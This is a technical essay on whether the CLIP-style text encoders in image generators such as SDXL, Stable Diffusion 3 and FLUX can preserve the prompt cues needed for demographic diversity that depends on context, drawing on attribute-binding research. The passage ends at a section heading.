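# Can the text encoder of an image generator support diversity that depends on context?

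## The claim, and how a text-to-image system works

A text-to-image system turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Systems such as Stable Diffusion, DALL·E 3 and FLUX learn to do this from very large collections of captioned images, and they reproduce the social patterns in those collections. For example, Wan, Wu and colleagues note in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) that the prompt "a doctor" tends to produce men and "a nurse" women. Developers and researchers have responded with diversity interventions, which change the model or the prompt and aim to widen the range of people shown, but these interventions make the pictures worse for some prompts even though they suit others.

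A doctor may be of any ethnicity or gender, so a hundred pictures generated from the prompt "a doctor" should show a varied group of people. The German army of 1943 consisted almost entirely of white men, and a hundred pictures of "a German soldier in 1943" should reflect that. The nationality and the date are cues, parts of the prompt that narrow who may plausibly appear. Context-conditional diversity means varying the people unless a cue settles who they are. A system that widens the range for both prompts follows an unconditional rule, roughly as Google's Gemini did in February 2024. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), the Google executive Raghavan conceded that Gemini's tuning had missed the cases where it should not have shown a range of people.

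Both requirements concern the distribution of people across many pictures from the same prompt. They depend on how often each kind of person appears and whether that frequency changes when the cue does. A single picture of a white male doctor or a Black woman doctor is therefore not a failure.

One explanation is that the failure occurs in the text encoder, the network that turns the prompt into vectors (lists of numbers) for the rest of the system. On this view, if those vectors do not encode the cue, the picture cannot depend on it.

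### From prompt to picture

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* that the tokenizer of T5, a Google language model, splits about 32 per cent of the words in a standard set of image captions. A surname or an unusual place name may therefore reach the text encoder in pieces that the encoder has to recombine.

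The text encoder then produces one vector for each token. It is a transformer, a network whose attention layers combine information from different tokens, so the vector for "soldier" can include information about "German". In the early versions of Stable Diffusion, the encoder produces at most 77 token vectors with 768 numbers in each, according to the survey *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023). Those versions use the text encoder from CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. CLIP does this matching with a single vector that summarizes the whole caption, called the pooled vector, which several later systems also pass to the image model. Stable Diffusion 3 uses the token vectors alongside it because the pooled vector keeps only coarse information about the text, according to *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers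 for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024).

In most of these systems the text encoder is frozen, meaning that it comes from another project and its weights do not change while the image model learns. The earlier *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), on which Stable Diffusion builds, describes a text encoder and an image model that learn together. With a frozen encoder, Esser and colleagues could compute the text vectors for their entire dataset once, before training, and store them. Training the image model does not recover any information that a frozen encoder drops from a caption.

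The picture itself begins as random noise. During training the system takes a captioned image, compresses it, adds noise ε of a known strength t to get a noisy version z_t, and asks the image model to predict the noise. If x is the caption and E(x) everything that the text encoder makes of it, training minimises the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, E(x))‖²

where ε_θ is the image model's prediction and θ stands for its weights. To generate a picture the system starts from pure noise and applies the image model over and over, removing a little noise at each step. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use a variant, rectified flow, in which the model predicts the direction of a straight path from noise to image, but the prompt enters that calculation in the same place.

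A given prompt always produces the same text vectors, E(x). A hundred pictures of a doctor show different people because the image model starts each picture from different random noise. Classifier-free guidance, a common setting, reduces that variety whatever the encoder does. It exaggerates the difference between the model's prediction with the prompt and its prediction without it. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a widely used technique that improves image quality but reduces diversity.

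The text vectors enter the image model mainly through attention. In the basic form, cross-attention, every position i in the emerging picture has a query vector q_i, and every token j has a key vector k_j and a value vector v_j, which the image model computes from the encoder's output. The position receives

o_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j, with weights a_ij proportional to exp(q_i · k_j / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors and the weights for each position add up to one. At a position where a face is forming, the weights might favour "soldier" and "German", and the blend of their value vectors then influences which face forms. The sum comes out the same in whatever order the tokens stand. Word order can affect the picture only because the encoder has already marked it in the token vectors.

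Older systems place this mechanism in the cross-attention layers of a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the picture in stages and then enlarges it again. Each of these layers uses the same finished text vectors. Newer systems use a diffusion transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and treats them as tokens too. In the version of Esser and colleagues, image and text tokens all take in information from one another in a single attention operation, so the text vectors also change from layer to layer. A diffusion transformer can therefore do some processing of the prompt itself, though it still starts from the encoder's output. Greenberg (2025), in *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, worked backwards from the published code and found that FLUX.1 gives every text token the same position label, which leaves the encoder as the source of word order there as well.

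The text encoders in image generators have changed a good deal in a few years. SDXL, from 2023, uses only CLIP, in two versions: OpenAI's original and a larger one from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation. Stable Diffusion 3 adds T5, which was trained only on text. FLUX.1 also uses both CLIP and T5, but T5 provides all the token vectors, which carry the prompt's detail. CLIP provides one pooled vector, which the model combines with the noise level and uses for what *SHIFT* (2026) calls global conditioning. FLUX.2 has no CLIP encoder. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025) describes an image model coupled to Mistral-3, a language model with 24 billion parameters that also accepts images.

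| System | Text encoder | What CLIP supplies | Image model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | OpenCLIP ViT-H | all token vectors | U-Net |
| SDXL | CLIP ViT-L, OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | all token vectors and the pooled vector | U-Net |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | the same two, with T5-XXL | half of the token vectors and the pooled vector | diffusion transformer |
| FLUX.1 | CLIP ViT-L, T5-XXL | the pooled vector only | diffusion transformer |
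| FLUX.2 | Mistral-3 (Qwen3 in the small Klein version) | nothing | diffusion transformer |

An explanation that rests on CLIP thus applies most directly to SDXL and its predecessors. It is less clear how well it applies to Stable Diffusion 3, whose T5 encoder is optional after training. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3* reports human comparisons in which the version without T5 won 46 per cent of the time on fidelity to the prompt, where 50 would mean no difference. The loss was larger for very complex prompts and for pictures containing a lot of written text.

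### The claim as an argument

The claim starts from a well-known weakness in attribute binding, the ability to match each attribute to the right object. When Podell and colleagues prompted SDXL for a penguin with a blue hat and red gloves, they got a red hat and blue gloves. They suspected that the pretrained text encoders and the way CLIP learns might be the cause. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* takes up a common description from earlier studies, that CLIP often works like a bag of words, a representation that records which concepts occur but not how they connect.

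From there the argument runs as follows, in about the strongest form one can give it:

1. CLIP-style text encoders bind weakly. Their vectors record which concepts a prompt contains far better than how those concepts connect.
2. A cue narrows who may appear only through such a connection: "German" and "1943" have to bear on the soldier. An encoder that loses connections therefore does not represent the cue in a form that could settle who the soldier is.
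3. An image model can condition only on what its text encoder passes on.
4. Varying the people for "a doctor" and not for "a German soldier in 1943" requires conditioning on the cue.
5. So an image model behind such an encoder cannot learn context-conditional diversity. Training can teach it to diversify always, or never, or to some fixed degree in between.

If the claim is right, better training examples won't help a developer who wants diversity that depends on context, and the developer will have to replace the encoder or put something in front of it. If the claim is wrong, the developer may be able to keep the encoder and change the examples.

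Premises 1 and 2 are empirical. Premise 3 is different, because it follows from how the systems work, and one can prove a precise version of it. Let E(x) include everything that reaches the image model from the prompt x: all the token vectors, the pooled vector if there is one, and the output of every encoder if there are several. The finished picture is a function of E(x), the random noise and settings such as the strength of guidance. The noise does not depend on the prompt. Hence, with the settings fixed,

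if E(x) = E(x′), then p_θ(picture | x) = p_θ(picture | x′) for every θ.

Two prompts with identical encodings produce the same distribution of pictures, and therefore the same distribution of gender, ethnicity and anything else in them. This is true for every setting of the weights θ, so no training can change it, regardless of the amount of data. Guidance does not change it either, because the prediction without the prompt is the same for both.

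Suppose that "a German soldier in 1943" and "a German soldier in 2023" had the same encoding, and that the training set contained equally many pictures of each. Suppose also that women appeared in 20 per cent of the 2023 pictures and none of the 1943 ones. The image model could not distinguish the two captions, so the best it could do under the training objective would be to reproduce the blend. It would show women 10 per cent of the time for both years, which is too low for 2023 and too high for 1943. Training on more pictures in the same proportions would only bring its output closer to 10 per cent.

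The example also indicates that the prompts to compare should differ in the cue and little else, such as one set in 1943 and one set in 2023, or one for a German soldier and one for a soldier of no stated nationality. Comparing a doctor with a German soldier would be a poor test, because nobody expects an encoder to confuse them.

The proof applies only to encodings that are exactly equal, not to ones that are merely similar. If two encodings differ at all, some function can tell them apart, and a neural network may learn to amplify a small difference into a large one. It may also fail to learn this if the difference is small compared with the other variation in the vectors, or if doing so rarely improves its performance in training. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how far a practical version of premise 3 extends beyond exact equality. The proof also covers only the text that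 enters the encoder, so if another program rewrites the prompt first, x is the rewritten prompt.

### Presence, retrieval, binding and use

Premise 2 relies heavily on the word "represent". To depict "a German soldier in 1943" correctly, a system has to meet up to four separate demands, and it can meet one while failing another.

The cue has to be present in the vectors, meaning that the encodings of prompts with 1943 and prompts with 2023 have to differ in some regular way from which one could recover the year. Researchers commonly test for this with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the frozen vectors. If the probe can identify the decade for prompts outside its training set, the vectors contain that information. A diversity intervention can also damage the cue after encoding. *FairImagen* (2025) describes a method that alters CLIP's prompt vectors to reduce the variation associated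 with gender or race, and warns that it may work less well on prompts with strong ties to a culture or a period, where removing the bias risks distorting the meaning. In a prompt about the German army of 1943, information about the period may be hard to separate from information about ethnicity.

When a cue in the prompt only points to a fact, the system needs to know that fact as well as preserve the cue. Wan and colleagues give the example of the Founding Fathers of the United States, whom DALL·E 3 depicted with a false mix of races when the prompt included a diversity instruction. The phrase "Founding Fathers" mentions neither race nor gender. Even if the encoder preserved it perfectly, the system would still need to retrieve facts about who these people were, whether from the encoder's training, from the captioned pictures used to train the image model, or from an outside source such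 as Wikipedia. Black Forest Labs says the language model in FLUX.2 contributes real-world knowledge. If so, at least part of this retrieval happens in the encoder.

Retrieval can be hard even without a diversity intervention. Wan and colleagues built a benchmark of 756 entries, each of which pairs a role in a historical event with the racial or gender groups that took part. When they gave DALL·E 3 prompts with no diversity instruction, its pictures correctly included or left out a given racial group 64.9 per cent of the time. The score doesn't identify the cause of the errors. The encoder may have represented the name of the event imprecisely, the system may not have contained the relevant fact, or the fact may have been available but had no effect on the picture.

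When a prompt describes more than one person, the encoder must also bind each attribute to the right person. "A Black officer and a white nurse" and "a white officer and a Black nurse" contain exactly the same words, so a pure bag of words would give them the same encoding, and the proof above would then rule out any difference between their pictures. A pure bag of words would still distinguish 1943 from 2023, because those words differ. Real encoders are not pure bags of words, and how close CLIP comes to being one has to be measured. But the two cases show that an encoder can lose the connections between words without losing the cues, whereas premise 2 infers the second loss from the first.

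Finally, the image model has to use the information it receives. Writing about linguistic structure in general, Spingarn and colleagues note that finding information in the text vectors does not establish that the image model uses it. In the soldier example, a probe might recover the year 1943 from the vectors without error, and the year might even change the uniform and the grain of the photograph. The image model might still vary the soldiers' faces as freely as it varies doctors' faces, because no example in its training had tied the range of people to the date.

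## Why CLIP confuses which attribute belongs to which object

CLIP's difficulty in matching attributes to objects is usually attributed to how it is trained. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced the training method, which takes a batch of captioned images and raises each image's similarity to its own caption while lowering its similarity to the others. When the other captions are unrelated, telling the right one apart requires very little grammar.

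### The contrastive loss

In a batch of N pairs, let u_i be the vector for image i and w_j the pooled vector for caption j, both scaled to length one. Their similarity is the cosine s_ij = u_i · w_j. The contrastive loss is

L = −(1/2N) Σ_i [ log( exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ) ) + log( exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ji/τ) ) ]

The sum over s_ij compares one image with all the captions, and the sum over s_ji compares one caption with all the images. The temperature τ sets how strongly a small difference in cosine similarity affects the loss.

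Suppose a batch holds four pictures with the captions "a red cube and a blue sphere", "a dog on a beach", "a plate of pasta" and "a bus in the rain". Suppose also that the text encoder is a bag of words, which ignores word order, and that the picture of the cube and sphere has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.10 with each of the others. At a temperature of τ = 0.05, the right caption gets exp(6) / (exp(6) + 3 exp(2)), or 95 per cent of the probability, and the image-to-caption loss for that picture is 0.05. The encoder has nearly solved the task without recording which object was red.

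If the bus is replaced with a captioned picture of a blue cube and a red sphere, a bag-of-words encoder gives the new caption the same vector as the original caption. Both captions then have a cosine of 0.30 with the original picture, so the right caption's share falls to 49 per cent and the loss rises to 0.71. An encoder that tracked which colour belonged to which object, and so gave the swapped caption a cosine of only 0.20, would reduce the loss to 0.16. Binding lowers the loss only in batches that contain a swap. If one batch in ten thousand does, learning to bind lowers the average loss for this picture by less than 0.0001.

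CLIP was trained on batches of about 32,000 image-caption pairs (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, 2023). A batch that large is more likely than a batch of four to include both a caption and its swapped version, but web collections contain few images whose captions use the same words for different arrangements. More data of the same kind may not help either. *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under idealised assumptions, a text encoder that cannot tell a caption from its swapped version can reach the same optimum of the training objective as one that can. The theorem shows that such an encoder exists, but not whether training produces one.

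The same training objective rewards CLIP for encoding cues such as "German" and "1943", because these words help it pick the right picture out of a random batch.

### Tests with swapped captions

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) gave the problem its current name. Its benchmark, ARO, draws on Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with detailed annotations. In 28,748 of the tests, a model compares a photograph with two captions, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door", and should give the correct one the higher similarity score. CLIP did so 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Two other vision-language models, BLIP and X-VLM, reached 88 and 87 per cent, so the photographs contain enough information to identify the correct caption in most cases.

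To test whether matching needs so little grammar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues scrambled the words of every caption in COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, and measured how often CLIP's top-ranked caption for a picture was still a correct one. CLIP scored 50.3 per cent with intact captions and 34.1 per cent with scrambled ones. It scored 42.0 per cent when only the nouns and adjectives were shuffled, which destroys binding but keeps the rest of the sentence in place. The complete scramble lowered the score by about a third, which suggests that CLIP has some sensitivity to word order. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe such losses as marginal, which understates them, but CLIP did keep about two thirds of its score without any of the original word order.

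Some of the wrong captions in ARO describe implausible things, such as an open cat, so a model can reject them without seeing the photograph. Kamath and colleagues gave ChatGPT only the captions from the same attribution tests, and it scored 80 per cent by judging which were plausible. Some of CLIP's 62 per cent may also come from the plausibility of the captions.

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, ICLR 2026) repeats the test without that clue, using computer-generated scenes whose colours are arbitrary. CLEVR shows simple shapes in eight colours. PUG:SPAR shows two animals, but certain colours always appear on the left and others on the right. PUG:SPARE, the paper's own extension, breaks this link between colour and position. CLIP scored the correct caption above the swapped one with an accuracy of 0.56 on CLEVR, 0.51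 on PUG:SPAR and 0.50 on PUG:SPARE, where guessing would give 0.50.

CLIP could do no better than guessing on this test because its text vector doesn't record which attribute belongs to which object, because its image vector doesn't, or because both do but in forms that the cosine doesn't compare. Only a loss in the text encoder would carry over to an image generator, which uses CLIP's text encoder without its image encoder and never computes a cosine between a caption and a finished picture.

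### The captions from which CLIP learns

If CLIP confuses attributes because its training lacked swapped captions, adding them should fix the problem. Yuksekgonul and colleagues continued CLIP's training on batches with added hard negatives, which were swapped captions and closely similar images. The resulting model, NegCLIP, scored 71 per cent on the attribution tests, up from 62. On a test of telling COCO captions from scrambled versions, where guessing gives 20 per cent, accuracy rose from 46 to 86 per cent. The larger gain on the second test suggests that NegCLIP learned to recognise scrambled sentences more than it learned to match attributes to objects.

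Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025), in *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, looked for the cause in the captions. Varying one property of web data at a time is prohibitively expensive, so they built an artificial dataset, MADMAN, whose pictures contain one or two handwritten digits. Each digit has six attributes, including colour, size, rotation and stroke thickness, and the caption lists some of them. They trained three small CLIP models from scratch on each of many versions of the dataset.

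The versions differ in four properties: how often a picture contains two objects, how often its caption mentions both, how many attributes the caption gives each object, and how often one object is salient. A salient digit sits in the centre of the picture, and the caption always mentions it first. To choose realistic settings, Gurung and colleagues annotated 100 image-caption pairs from CC12M, a web collection. About 95 per cent of the images contained several objects, the captions mentioned roughly 60 per cent of the objects, each object had 0.57 attributes on average, and around 90 per cent of the images had a salient object. They found by experiment that the ideal settings were two objects in every picture and caption, an average of 3.5 attributes per object, and no salient object.

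They then swapped one attribute between the two digits in a caption and measured how often the model preferred the true version, which guessing would achieve 50 per cent of the time. They counted only pictures in which the model recognised the attribute on both digits, so that recognition failures would not affect the score.

| Training of the small CLIP model | Colour | Size | Rotation | Thickness |
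|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic data | 50.5 | 54.5 | 50.9 | 50.1 |
| Realistic data, larger model and batch | 54.7 | 65.5 | 74.0 | 55.4 |
| Realistic data with swapped captions added | 77.1 | 75.7 | 74.8 | 62.4 |
| Ideal data | 94.7 | 91.3 | 92.4 | 90.0 |
| Ideal data, realistic saliency | 55.7 | 57.5 | 61.9 | 57.8 |
| Ideal data, realistic number of attributes | 51.4 | 60.3 | 53.7 | 55.6 |
| Ideal data, realistic share of two-object pictures | 83.5 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 91.9 |
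| Ideal data, realistic share of two-object captions | 95.9 | 94.6 | 93.8 | 91.1 |
| Ideal data, larger model and batch | 100.0 | 98.5 | 99.9 | 99.4 |

With the same network and loss, changing only the data raises accuracy on colour from chance to 94.7 per cent, so CLIP's design does not rule out matching attributes to the right objects. A larger model and batch helped with rotation but did almost nothing for colour. Swapped captions helped more, but still left a wide gap.

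When attributes are sparse, the loss rarely penalizes an encoder for confusing them, because a caption needs at least two attributes before they can be confused, and at an average of 0.57 per object few captions have that many. Too many attributes also hurt. Accuracy fell again beyond about 3.5 per object, probably because a long list of attributes identifies the picture even if the encoder hasn't learned which digit each one describes. Saliency can have a similar effect. If one object dominates both the picture and the caption, an encoder can match them using only that object's attributes.

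In Gurung and colleagues' results, sparse attributes look at least as damaging as saliency, which they single out as perhaps the main limit on real data. Making only the number of attributes realistic lowered the colour score to 51.4 per cent, compared with 55.7 for saliency, and did more harm on four of the six attributes.

Digits on a black grid are very different from web photographs, and the description "realistic" rests on only 100 annotated pairs. The experiments also measure binding by matching captions with images, so they explain why CLIP's two encoders fail when used together, but they don't show that the text encoder has lost any information.

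### What a linear probe recovers from the text vector

To examine the text encoder alone, one has to leave the pictures out. Koishigarina and colleagues did this with linear probes, one for each kind of object. If f(x) is the frozen pooled vector for caption x, the probe for object o predicts the attribute

â_o = the a with the largest value of w_(o,a) · f(x) + b_(o,a)

where w and b are the probe's weights. Given the vector for "blue cylinder and red cube", the cube probe should return red and the cylinder probe blue. Two shapes out of three, each in one of eight colours, make 192 possible descriptions on CLEVR. The researchers kept some of these descriptions out of training and tested the probes on them.

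The probes on text vectors scored 1.00 on CLEVR, 0.99 on PUG:SPAR and 1.00 on PUG:SPARE. With two smaller versions of CLIP, they scored 0.98 or 0.99 throughout. These scores would be impossible if the pooled vector recorded only which words occurred.

How impressive these results are depends on the baseline. With eight colours, blind guessing scores 0.12, the figure that Koishigarina and colleagues report for CLEVR. A bag of words does better because it narrows the answer to the colours in the caption. In seven cases out of eight, the two objects have different colours and the guess is right half the time. In the remaining case they share a colour and the guess is always right. The best score for a pure bag of words is therefore about 7/8 × 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.56. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026), which probes the image encoder DINOv2, uses a baseline of this kind. Its baseline is given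 only which features are present, treats every combination of them as existing, and scores 71.9 per cent.

As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues also trained CLIP's encoders from random weights to list the attributes in an input, without rewarding them for linking those attributes to objects. Probes scored 0.66 on the resulting image vectors and 0.85 on the text vectors. The text score is well above the 0.56 possible with a true bag of words. The control's text vectors therefore kept some information about which attribute belonged to which object, even though its training didn't require this. This is presumably because a transformer mixes information about word order into everything it computes.

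The control was meant to represent an encoder without binding, but a probe could still recover a good deal of binding information that the encoder's training didn't require. The score of 1.00 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. A high probe score is weak evidence that the information is prominent in the vector.

The results for crowded scenes are stronger evidence that the vectors record which colour belongs to which object. Koishigarina and colleagues raised the number of CLEVR objects from two to ten and counted a prediction as correct only if it included every colour of the target shape. With ten objects spread over three shapes, knowing which colours are present helps little in identifying the colours of the cubes. Accuracy still stayed above 0.8 on text vectors, but it fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6 on image vectors, perhaps because objects in a caption come as separate words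 while objects in a picture overlap.

A linear probe can also miss binding information, so a low score would be weak evidence that the information is absent. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, linear probes recovered less of it than probes that could multiply pairs of vector components, and most of the binding information in DINOv2 had that quadratic form.

### A linear map that repairs the match

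CLIP's image vectors passed the probe test as well, at 0.96 on CLEVR. Both halves of CLIP thus contain the colours of the objects, and yet the cosine between them hardly reflects it. Koishigarina and colleagues infer that the two encoders record binding along different directions. To test this they inserted a matrix A on the text side and replaced the usual similarity with

s(image, caption) = f_image · A f_text

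Training changed only the linear map A and left both encoders frozen, with swapped captions among the negatives. Accuracy at choosing the correct caption rose from 0.58 to 0.95 on the held-out CLEVR scenes, from 0.53 to 0.97 on PUG:SPAR and from 0.50 to 0.94 on PUG:SPARE. On CLEVR, the cosine between the weights of the image probes and those of the text probes also rose, from 0.20 before the map to 0.75 after it. A linear map cannot add information to a vector, so the text vectors must already have contained the information needed to match captions correctly.

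A variant of this experiment supports the explanation that CLIP confuses attributes because its training batches lack swapped captions. When Koishigarina and colleagues trained the map without adding swapped captions, it still reached 0.95 on CLEVR, whose scenes combine so few shapes and colours that ordinary batches already contain many near-swaps. With COCO's photographs, training without added swaps left the attribution score on ARO at 0.64, about where CLIP began, and adding them raised it to 0.69.

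However, the map trained on COCO lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, a test of naming the main object in a photograph, from 0.56 to 0.46. More seriously, the repair failed on new pairings of attribute and object. The tests above hold out only whole descriptions, so "brown cube and red cylinder" may be new at test time even though brown cubes appeared in training. On a dataset from earlier work that keeps every brown cube out of training, the map scored 1.29 per cent, against 94.3 per cent when every pairing had appeared. It had learned how CLIP's text vectors represent a brown cube rather than a general rule for attaching brown to objects. Gurung and colleagues add that the datasets in this study are too simple to settle how CLIP binds attributes to objects.

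The frozen encoder preserves enough information to distinguish "red cube and blue sphere" from "blue cube and red sphere", at least in short and regular captions. But an image model may need to be trained on a particular pairing, or something close to it, before it can interpret that pairing correctly.

### Reconstructing the caption

Three years earlier, Kamath and colleagues had reached a more pessimistic view of the text encoder, also without using images. They trained T5-large, a language model, to reconstruct captions from their pooled vectors alone, using text from Conceptual Captions, a set of about three million web captions. They tested it on 18,100 constructed prompts, from "a cat" up to "an orange cat chasing a dog", and counted only exact reconstructions. The nouns in the prompts were matched at random so that the language model could not rely on common pairings.

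| Text encoder | Exact reconstructions |
|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 13.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 28.5% |
| NegCLIP | 28.6% |
| SBERT, trained on text alone | 41.6% |
| T5 trained to make captions recoverable | 92.9% |

A single vector can therefore hold nearly all of these prompts, but the decoder recovered fewer of them from CLIP's vectors. On prompts where attributes must go with the right object, Kamath and colleagues found that when the decoder recovered all the right words from the vectors of CLIP ViT-L/14, which SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 use, it put them in the wrong order 55.5 per cent of the time.

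That is far below the probe score of 1.00, even though both results come from the same version of CLIP. But the probe only has to choose among eight colours for a given shape, after training on captions with exactly the same pattern. The decoder has to produce the whole sentence, after training on web captions that seldom resemble the test prompts. The decoder's own biases also affect its output. Kamath and colleagues concede that it may write "a dog chasing a cat" simply because that event is more common.

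Exact reconstruction can fail even when the vector has lost nothing relevant. CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 81.8 per cent on prompts like "an orange cat" but only 33.0 per cent on prompts like "a cat". The shorter prompts can't be harder to store, but the decoder tended to add details to them, turning "a tarantula" into "a tarantula in a hand". *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) has a related problem with a different method, which searches for the text whose CLIP vector is closest to a given one. For CLIP ViT-L/14, the search recovered 34.4 per cent of the original words, even ignoring order, and the paper suggests bag-of-words behaviour as a possible cause. But the texts the search found had an average cosine of 0.89 with the target, while the original caption would have scored 1. Since the search missed this better match, some of the missing words may still have been in the vector.

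Even with these reservations, the pattern across prompts is informative. The score dropped from 81.8 per cent for one object with one adjective to 23.6 per cent for two objects with an adjective each, as in "an orange cat and a brown dog". "A German soldier" has one object and one adjective. If the results carry over from animals to people, the text encoder should have much less trouble attaching "German" to a lone soldier than matching each of two soldiers with the right nationality.

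Kamath and colleagues describe the ability to reconstruct a caption from its text vector as necessary for good matching but not sufficient. They collected pairs of photographs whose captions differ by one word and checked whether CLIP assigned both photographs to the right captions. CLIP failed on 96 per cent of pairs when the decoder had failed to reconstruct at least one caption, and still failed on 59 per cent when it had reconstructed both. The evidence for necessity is a correlation and depends on the decoder. The linear map raised matching to 0.95 with the same text vectors, which contradicts any stronger reading.

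### From matching to generating

Like the decoder of Kamath and colleagues, an image model must construct something whole from the text vectors. It usually learns from web captions, in which swapped descriptions are rare, whereas the probe learns from a balanced set of red cubes and blue spheres with the colour as the answer. Reconstruction is therefore the better guide to what an image model is likely to learn from ordinary training, while the probe is the better guide to what careful training might still extract.

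The image model's loss favours binding more than CLIP's does. CLIP's loss compares a caption with the others in its batch, so it penalises mixing up attributes only when the batch contains a similar caption with the attributes swapped. An image model predicts the noise in one picture. If the caption is "a red cube and a blue sphere" and the model's prediction makes the cube blue, the error is larger whatever else is in the batch. Every picture with two coloured objects therefore provides some training signal for getting the colours right, most of all at high noise levels, where the picture itself does not yet reveal them. Sparse captions are still a problem, because a caption that omits the colours gives the model nothing to bind.

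Cross-attention also provides the kind of repair that the matrix A made for matching. Its learned linear maps, which turn text vectors into keys and values, can bring out a direction that has little effect on CLIP's cosine similarity. However, the matrix, the probes and the decoder all worked on the pooled vector, while most generators take their detail from the token vectors. *TIE* (2026) reports that the first self-attention layer of CLIP's text encoder already links an attribute to its object, and it uses the strength of that attention to steer image generation.

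None of this guarantees a correct picture. Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite a case in which the image generator DALL·E, given the prompt "a disabled woman leading a meeting", showed an able-bodied leader and a disabled person in the audience. It drew "a blonde woman leading a meeting" correctly. Because the two prompts have the same grammar, a general inability to represent that grammar would not by itself explain why only one failed. More likely, the image model received only a weak link between "disabled" and the woman, and the usual look of people leading meetings in its training pictures outweighed it. A weak link would have been enough for "blonde" because the prompt matched that usual look.

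## How the image model reads the prompt

The linear probes and the reconstruction experiments tested CLIP's pooled vector, which Stable Diffusion 2.1 does not use. The image model reads 77 token vectors instead, and a connection that is hard to recover from the pooled vector may be easy to recover from those.

### What each token vector can contain

CLIP's tokenizer turns "a red cube and a blue ball" into a start marker, seven words and an end-of-text marker, and then adds 68 padding tokens to fill the encoder's 77 places. In each attention layer of the text encoder, token i receives

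Σ_{j ≤ i} b_ij u_j

where u_j is a vector that the layer computes from token j, and the weights b_ij add up to one. The condition j ≤ i is the causal mask, which limits each token to itself and the tokens on its left.

The vector for "red" therefore contains nothing about the cube, and the vector for "cube" can include "red" but not "blue". Ideally, the vector for "ball" would include "blue" and leave out "red", but the mask lets it draw on every word before it. In "a German soldier in 1943", the vector for "soldier" can include the nationality but not the year, which comes later. Changing the wording to "in 1943, a German soldier" lets it include both. T5's encoder has no causal mask, so each token's vector can draw on the whole prompt.

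The end-of-text token follows all the words and can draw on all of them. CLIP computes the pooled vector from this token, so the contrastive loss acts directly on it alone. The word vectors are trained only indirectly, through their contribution to the end-of-text vector. *CCG Diffusion* (2026) infers that the word vectors probably represent poorly which attribute belongs to which object. Its evidence is suggestive at best. Adjusting the attention maps tended to help Stable Diffusion more, while adding placement instructions to the prompt tended to help Sana more. Sana uses the language model Gemma as its text encoder.

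Language models normally use a padding mask to exclude padding tokens from the computation. CLIP has no such mask, as *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) points out, so its padding vectors also contain information from the prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.4 pads with the end-of-text token, while version 2.1 uses an exclamation mark. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) found that the end-of-text and padding vectors form a single cluster in version 1.4 and separate clusters in version 2.1.

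### How a colour reaches the wrong object

A U-Net uses these vectors through cross-attention, which gives each position i in the picture a weighted sum of value vectors, o_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j. The image model computes each token's key k_j = W_K e_j and value v_j = W_V e_j from the encoder's vector e_j, using learned matrices W_K and W_V. If e_j also carries a colour that belongs to another word, that colour can therefore reach every position that gives weight to token j.

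In a simplified example, only two tokens matter at a position where the ball is forming. The vector for "ball" carries blue at a strength of 0.6 and red at 0.2. The end-of-text vector carries both colours at 0.5 and adds both to each object. With weights of 0.7 on "ball" and 0.3 on end-of-text, the position receives 0.57 of blue and 0.29 of red. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, it receives 0.52 of blue and 0.44 of red, and the ball could easily come out in the wrong colour.

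This risk is lower for a prompt with a lone soldier, because "German" and "1943" may still both affect the right face even if the summary merely mixes them together.

In systems that use CLIP, the end-of-text vector strongly influences the picture. *Follow the Flow* (2025) generated pictures from that vector alone with SDXL-Turbo, a faster version of SDXL, and 62 per cent of them matched the prompt, compared with 73 per cent for the full sequence. *STEDiff* (2026) obtained similar pictures from Stable Diffusion when it kept only one of the many end-of-text vectors. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) replaced either the word vectors or the end-of-text vector with zeros or random noise, and the pictures followed the prompt better when the end-of-text vector was left intact.

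In *Padding Tone* (2025), images generated from the end-of-text vector alone had a CLIP text-to-image similarity of 0.30 with SDXL, compared with 0.34 for the full sequence. With Stable Diffusion 2, the similarities were 0.31 and 0.33. CLIP's scores barely change when two objects exchange colours, so they are weak evidence about binding. But they indicate that the older image models take much of a prompt's content from the same vector that CLIP turns into its pooled vector. The experiments on pooled vectors are therefore more relevant to these models than the design of cross-attention would suggest.

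### Exchanging vectors between prompts

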